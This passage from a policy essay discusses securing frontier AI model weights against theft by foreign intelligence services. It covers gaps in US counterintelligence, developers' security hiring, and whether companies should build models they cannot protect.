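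In July, about a month after the order, former officials criticized US counterintelligence. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the House Intelligence Committee that it had fallen far behind, partly because fighting terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House had issued directives to protect quantum research from foreign spies but set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

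Meanwhile, developers have built some defensive capacity themselves. According to Constantin, OpenAI made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security in 2025, and a former head of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff. It also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that state-backed groups might pressure employees after they join.

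### Is each side waiting for the other?

The government offers help to companies that want it but has not set a level of security they must reach. Anthropic wants a legal requirement but has not proposed a level for it. Both have left the hardest decision, which attackers a developer must be able to stop, to a future rule.

The requests have also changed little. The Cipher Brief's 2025 article called for secret threat briefings, official security guidance and a lead agency for AI. More than a year later, Feith was still asking for lasting channels for secret warnings and government help with vetting.

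Developers and the government have both taken steps, and each can do much of the work without the other. Anthropic has tested isolated systems, and OpenAI has audited its own security. A company can remove unnecessary access without a government partner, and an agency can warn a company about a planned attack without a new law. Former White House official Anne Neuberger's view that someone should require developers to do more is therefore compatible with the view that the government should help them more.

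A company has a better excuse for waiting on the government when a measure needs both of them, such as checking job applicants against secret government records. Even then, the company can prepare by deciding which jobs need the check and limiting what new employees can access until it gets the results.

### Should a company build a model it cannot protect?

Some critics conclude that a company should not build a dangerous model it cannot protect. On this view, the company remains responsible even if only a government could stop the thief, because the company can always choose not to build the model.

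In its strictest form, the rule would forbid too much, because no defense is perfect, not even SL5. It would also have forbidden the US government's Manhattan Project, which, as Feith recalls, Soviet spies penetrated despite its secrecy and military protection. A workable version would forbid a model only if the likely harm from theft, given the protection available, outweighed the benefits of building it.

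Developers answer that a less careful rival would soon build a similar model, which a state could steal instead. Karnofsky makes a similar argument against slowing down alone.

The strength of the argument that "someone else would build it" depends on how soon a rival would catch up. If the rival is a month behind, restraint delays the danger by a month, but if it is a year behind, a careful company that builds the model would be giving a foreign state a chance to steal something it could not get elsewhere for a year. The argument is also a prediction about other companies, each of which can use it to justify the same decision.

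A company has options short of never building a model. It can postpone training until it has finished a particular security measure, or keep the finished model in a small, isolated facility and offer it to few users. Either choice would reduce its revenue and perhaps its lead, but would show that it treats protection as a condition of building the model.

Governments could encourage such choices without banning a model. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) proposed giving AI companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if they had verifiable protection against foreign theft. A company that needs a gigawatt of power would have a strong reason to improve its security before it started training.

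Anthropic's June framework would intervene later. For dangerous models, it suggests fines, a ban on deploying further models, and limits on the use of those already deployed. But a spy can steal a model before the company releases it. A rule that applies only at deployment could leave a developer free to train a model it cannot protect and keep it on its own servers, which a foreign intelligence service may already have access to.
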